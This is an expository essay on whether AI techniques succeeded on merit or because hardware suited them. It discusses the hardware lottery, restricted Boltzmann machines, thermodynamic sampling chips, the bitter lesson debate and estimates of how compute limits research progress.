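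In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested many proposed changes to the Transformer in a single codebase. Most made no meaningful difference. Those that helped were mostly minor changes or had been developed in the same codebase, which suggests that some gains depend on implementation details and don't carry over to other code. SwiGLU was one of the few simple changes that helped, and Gundlach and colleagues later measured its gain at 17%.

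The most recent comparison, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), by Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford, concerns optimisers. Earlier papers had claimed that various new optimisers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues tuned ten optimisers separately on models with 100 million to 1.2 billion weights. They showed that comparing runs before the end of training can identify the wrong optimiser as the best, because the ranking may change as the step size shrinks.

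The best new optimisers were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast on the largest. They had been claimed to be 1.4 to 2 times as fast.

One of the best was Muon, the speedrun's most successful invention. Muon treats all the weights between two layers as a single table of numbers and evens out each update so that no one direction dominates. According to the speedrun's documentation, it learns from about 1.5 times less text, which is close to the advantage Wen and colleagues found on models of about the same size. But the gain shrinks as models get larger, whereas the transformer's advantage grew. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model thousands of times larger, still adopted a version of Muon.

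## Did the winning methods win on merit, or because the hardware suited them?

Tuning two methods equally hard makes a comparison fairer, but both still run on the same chips, which may suit one of them better. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argued that ideas have often succeeded because they fit the available hardware and software, not because they were better than the alternatives. She calls this winning the hardware lottery. If she is right, computers sped up good ideas and also influenced which ideas looked good.

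### The wrong chips for neural networks

Hooker's main example is the neural network. An ordinary processor of the 1980s and 1990s followed instructions one at a time and fetched its numbers from memory through a single channel. Neural networks mostly multiply large tables of numbers, so that channel soon limited how fast they could run. A few companies did build parallel computers, such as the Connection Machine of 1985, but Hooker writes that most of these designs favoured logic programming, then the leading approach to AI. Chips made for neural networks had no mass market to pay for improvements. The video game market eventually paid for the graphics processor, which happened to suit neural networks very well.

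She writes that most of the necessary algorithms had existed for decades and blames the delay largely on hardware. She is right about AlexNet, which no computer of 1989 could have trained. But she leaves out the badly chosen starting weights and S-shaped units that held deep networks back until about 2010, which could be fixed without new chips.

A newer example is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to keep track of how the parts of an object fit together. Hooker cites a 2019 paper by Barham and Isard, who found that its unusual operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips optimised for matrix multiplication. Testing capsule networks at scale therefore costs far more than testing a standard design. This handicap doesn't show that capsule networks would have won on other chips, and Hooker concedes that it is hard to tell how an idea would have done on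 different hardware.

Successful methods also influence which chips get built. A new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers design for methods that already have paying customers. A method that gets ahead early can then stay ahead because later chips are built around it. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), a paper about research in the era of large language models, draws on Hooker's essay and recommends that researchers write algorithms for chips that aren't yet widely available, partly to help create a market for those chips.

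### Did the RBM lose the lottery?

Hardware did put the RBM at a disadvantage in one respect. Accurate training requires samples from the freely running network, and each sampling step starts from the result of the one before. A graphics processor can run thousands of these sampling chains in parallel, but it still has to run the steps within each chain in order.

If the weights and biases in the three-unit network with two valleys are doubled, a chain takes about 22,000 steps on average to cross from one valley to the other. A thousand chains that start in the same valley and run for 22 steps each also take 22,000 steps in total, but only about one of them will have crossed. The network should spend about half its time in each valley, so the counts would still be badly wrong.

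This remained a problem long after 2002. Desjardins, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Tempering*, wrote that the usual sampling was often "crippled by poor mixing", meaning that chains rarely moved between valleys. Chains move much more freely in the upper layers of a deep belief network, so the team trained extra layers above an RBM and used them to help the RBM's chains move between valleys.

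Contrastive divergence needs only one step, and most of that step is matrix multiplication. Raina and colleagues ran it up to 73 times faster on a graphics card than on an ordinary processor. The Lugano group sped up backpropagation 40-fold, though on different machines from Raina's. Graphics processors therefore seem to have suited RBMs about as well as they suited the methods that replaced them.

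RBMs lost mainly on merit as a way to learn features for a classifier, since they also lost when hardware gave their rivals no obvious advantage. K-means clustering beat them with the same number of features, and rectified units removed most of the need for pretraining when large labelled datasets were available.

As a way to generate images, it lost to models that avoid long chains. The variational autoencoder of 2013 turns a random code into an image in a single pass through a network. The generative adversarial network (GAN) of 2014 does the same, but is trained against a second network that learns to tell real images from generated ones. In the paper introducing GANs, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues estimated how much probability several models gave to unseen images. On MNIST digits, the GAN scored 225 and a deep belief network 138, on a logarithmic scale where higher is better. On faces,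 the scores were 2,057 and 1,909. They warned that the estimates were noisy and unreliable for large images, so the size of the lead means little.

Diffusion models, which produced the next large improvement in image generation, use a sequence of random steps. During training, a program gradually adds noise to an image until nothing recognisable remains, and the model learns to reverse each small change. Each step is easy because it doesn't have to jump between widely separated groups of probable images.

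### Giving the Boltzmann machine its own chip

Extropic, an American start-up, is designing the kind of chip that Boltzmann machines would have needed if they lost out because of hardware. The chip's transistor circuits act as the machine's units, switching on or off at random with the right probabilities. Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025) describe the design in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* and cite Hooker's hardware-lottery argument as a reason to try it. All but one of them work for Extropic, so their results are company claims.

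The first model considered was a single Boltzmann machine trained on small black-and-white pictures of clothing. It mixed slowly, as earlier machines had, and the quality of its pictures stopped improving during training and eventually fell.

Their alternative is a diffusion model with a separate Boltzmann machine for each step. The energy of each machine has two parts:

E = (penalty for differing from the noisy input) + (learned energy)

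The penalty keeps the output near the input, so the chain no longer has to visit every low-energy region. A typical machine is a grid of 70 × 70 units, most of them linked to 12 others. As in an RBM, the units form two groups and no unit is linked to another in its own group, so the chip can update a whole group at once. The learning rule is still essentially the one from 1985.

Jelinčič and colleagues estimate that the single machine would use several orders of magnitude more energy per picture than the chain on the same hardware. This is the closest we have to a fair test of whether the Boltzmann machine lost because the hardware didn't suit it, though it is imperfect because Extropic's machines have far fewer links per unit than an RBM. The result suggests that better chips alone would not have been enough. The machine also needed an idea from diffusion models, which researchers had developed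 on conventional computers.

The energy needed for one picture is roughly

E = T × K × L² × e

where T is the number of machines in the chain, K the number of sampling rounds in each, L the width of the grid and e the energy of one unit's update. With 8 machines, 250 rounds, a width of 70 and 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per update, this comes to about 20 billionths of a joule. Jelinčič and colleagues estimate that a graphics processor needs about 10,000 times as much to make pictures of similar quality.

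Jelinčič and colleagues had built and measured only the circuit that produces random bits. They simulated the rest of the computer on graphics processors and used a physical model to estimate its energy use. The Quantum Insider, in its report on the journal version, *Researchers Propose Thermodynamic Computing Architecture That Could Dramatically Reduce AI Energy Use*, adds that the test images are far simpler than what leading AI systems handle. Scaling is also unsolved. Adding hidden units to the machines without adding links sometimes made the pictures worse, and for colour photographs the researchers needed a conventional neural network alongside the machines.

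A separate study, *Generative Models on Analog Hardware with Dynamics* (2026), used a simulation of Extropic's model as a baseline. The simulation scored 112.8 on greyscale clothing pictures, compared with 200.8 for another model meant for special hardware. The score measures how much the statistics of generated pictures differ from those of real ones, so lower is better. This is evidence that outsiders can train the model, but it doesn't test the energy claim.

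In its announcement *From One to One Billion* (2026), Extropic says it has since shipped dozens of desktop systems based on a small first chip and finished designing a larger chip, Z1, with 269,568 random units. It plans early access to Z1 in 2027. The company gives a sampling rate above 50 million per second and power below one watt for Z1, but no measured results. If Z1 drew a full watt and updated every unit 50 million times per second, each update would take about 74 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, 37 times the figure in the 2025 paper. The saving would then be about 270-fold instead of 10,000-fold. The real energy per update may be lower, because Extropic gives only limits for the sampling rate and power.

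Normal Computing, another start-up, made a chip called CN101 in June 2025 and got data from it that August, according to ARIA's *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026). ARIA, a British research agency that funds the project, describes a 1,000-fold gain in energy efficiency as a target and says it is still unclear how far the approach can scale.

Other researchers have found signs that current methods reflect the chips available. *A full-stack view of probabilistic computing with p-bits* (2023) claims that mainstream algorithms became popular partly because they suited ordinary processors. It also describes a working system for training Boltzmann machines, in which a special sampler produces around 100 random updates per nanosecond and a conventional processor adjusts the weights. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) points out that diffusion models could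 rely more on sampling and less on neural networks. On this account, the present balance suits existing hardware but is not mathematically necessary. Whitelam (2025), in *Generative thermodynamic computing*, goes further and proposes a physical system whose natural motion would turn noise into structured data without a neural network to remove the noise.

### Where RBMs are still useful

RBMs have survived best in physics. The state of a quantum magnet with N spins assigns a number, called an amplitude, to every one of its 2ᴺ possible arrangements. For 100 spins that is about 10³⁰ numbers, far too many to store. In 2017 Giuseppe Carleo and Matthias Troyer used an RBM as a compact formula for them. The visible units represent the spins, and adding up the contributions of all the hidden patterns gives

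amplitude(v) = e^(Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ) × Πⱼ (1 + e^(zⱼ))

where zⱼ is the total of hidden unit j. The hidden units are independent once the spins are fixed, so the sum over all hidden patterns reduces to one factor per hidden unit. Amplitudes can be negative or complex, so the weights have to be complex numbers.

Carleo and Troyer had no training data. Their program adjusted the weights to lower the magnet's physical energy. This calculation uses only ratios of amplitudes, in which the constant Z cancels, so the program never had to compute Z, though it still had to sample arrangements of the spins. On standard models of magnets, the program became more accurate as they added hidden units, and it matched or beat leading methods in accuracy. Physicists have since adopted deeper networks, including transformers, for harder cases.

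Work on RBM training also continues. *Fast training and sampling of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Béreux, 2024) builds on the finding that an RBM learns the main patterns in its data one after another. When the data forms distinct clusters, sampling slows sharply as each new pattern appears, and the weight updates become inaccurate. The new procedure reduces this slowdown early in training. It also saves copies of the model as training proceeds and swaps states between them, so that sampling chains can move between clusters in an early copy, where the barriers are low, and then return to the finished model. In the reported tests, this outperformed earlier optimised sampling methods. These are improvements in method, as contrastive divergence was, and they need no special chip.

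### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, claimed in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that 70 years of AI research show that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective "by a large margin". He wrote that researchers tend to assume their computers will stay as they are, which would make building in human knowledge one of the few ways to improve. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and general methods soon overtake the specialised ones. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

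Sutton's position differs somewhat from the sceptic's, because he values methods that turn extra computation into better results, and somebody has to invent those methods. RBMs do badly by this standard, because extra parallel computing power allows more Markov chains but not longer ones. The transformer does well, because its advantage over the LSTM grows with compute.

Chips still affect which methods can use more computation. During training, a transformer can process all the fragments of a passage at once, while an LSTM must process them in order, so graphics processors suit the transformer much better. But when Gundlach and colleagues compared the two by arithmetic operations instead of running time, the transformer still did better, so it won at least partly on merit. Hardware may have helped it indirectly, by giving researchers more reason to spend years tuning a design that ran fast.

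Six days after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that the human contribution had moved rather than disappeared. He pointed out that people designed convolutional networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture. He thought that making a network learn this from examples would multiply the computation many times. People also choose the architecture, plan the training and label the data. When a network mistakes a stop sign with tape on it for a speed-limit sign, collecting more labelled pictures to correct the error takes human effort, and so would programming in a sense of colour.

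AlexNet supports his point about convolution, because its first layer would have needed over 100 million weights without it. But later evidence favours Sutton. In 2020 Google researchers introduced the vision transformer, which has very little built-in knowledge of how images are laid out. It did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained only on ImageNet, but overtook them after training on 300 million photographs. The built-in knowledge was valuable when data was limited, but less so with more data and compute.

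Brooks also objected that Moore's law was slowing and that only very large companies could afford the biggest networks, which he called unsustainable. Universities can indeed no longer afford the biggest training runs, but training compute has kept growing rapidly because companies have spent more.

Sutton disagrees that language models are the best example of his lesson. In September 2025 he told Patel that they rely heavily on human knowledge, in the form of written text, and that he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025) summarises his complaints that language models waste compute, depend on a limited supply of human data, lack a true model of the world and cannot keep learning. Patel accepted parts of this but argued that imitating people and learning from experience complement each other.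 Reasoning models fit Patel's view fairly well, because they learn first from human text and then from rewards.

### Does compute produce the ideas as well?

Even if a method wins on merit, researchers may have needed a large computer to find it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations used to pretrain two openly documented language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

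Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no floating-point operations, often because they were faster ways to do the same calculation, though some still required many chips for testing. For the rest, compute per innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Computing power per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so spending on experiments must have risen too.

Barnett also estimated that researchers could have developed about half of these innovations with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, and about half with no more hardware than eight H100 processors. The transformer, the most valuable innovation in Gundlach and colleagues' estimates, meets both limits. Its experiments used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a machine with eight graphics processors, which would take five or six days at full speed. The same computation would have taken LeCun's 1989 workstation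 over five million years.

The most important idea of the period needed little computing power by the standards of its time, but more than was available in 1989. Earlier ideas needed much less. Hinton tested contrastive divergence on networks of twelve units, and finding a better range of starting weights mostly required working out how derivatives shrink.

Barnett's estimates leave out failed experiments and much of the later work that confirmed an innovation at larger scale, so the real totals were higher. But researchers with less compute would probably have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones sooner. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically, unless they were very tight.

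Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether more research labour can make up for a lack of experimental compute. This matters for the future because AI systems might soon supply labour in enormous quantities. They combined research compute K and labour L into a single quantity of research effort:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

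Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose both inputs start at 1, γ is a half, and labour then grows a hundredfold while compute stays fixed. If σ is 2, research effort grows about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, it only doubles, and adding more labour would raise it little further.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at what companies bought as prices changed. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company that minimises its costs should use σ% more compute per worker. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

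One version of the model uses research compute as the input, which became much cheaper relative to wages. The other uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. Each of these experiments became more expensive, because the largest models grew faster than the price of compute fell.

| Data used | σ for research compute | σ for near-frontier experiments |
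|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The two versions give opposite answers. A value above 1 means labour can largely replace compute, while a value near 0 means extra labour is almost useless without more experiments. Values below 0 are impossible in the model, but most of the negative values are too uncertain to distinguish from 0.

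Neither answer is secure. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation in the second version, which could push σ towards 0 whatever its true value. The first version is fragile too, because σ falls below 1 with the different price calculation. That reverses the conclusion, although they describe all their checks as qualitatively similar.

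Barnett's figures give some reason to doubt that useful experiments must grow as fast as the largest models. Compute per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, while training compute grew about fourfold, so a typical innovation needed a shrinking fraction of the compute in a leading training run. But his figures leave out the large confirming experiments that the second version is about.

Economists still treated the question as open in autumn 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experimental compute among several possible bottlenecks, while *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) deliberately leaves it out of its model. Whitfill and Wu plan to measure σ with randomised trials rather than infer it from what companies chose to buy.
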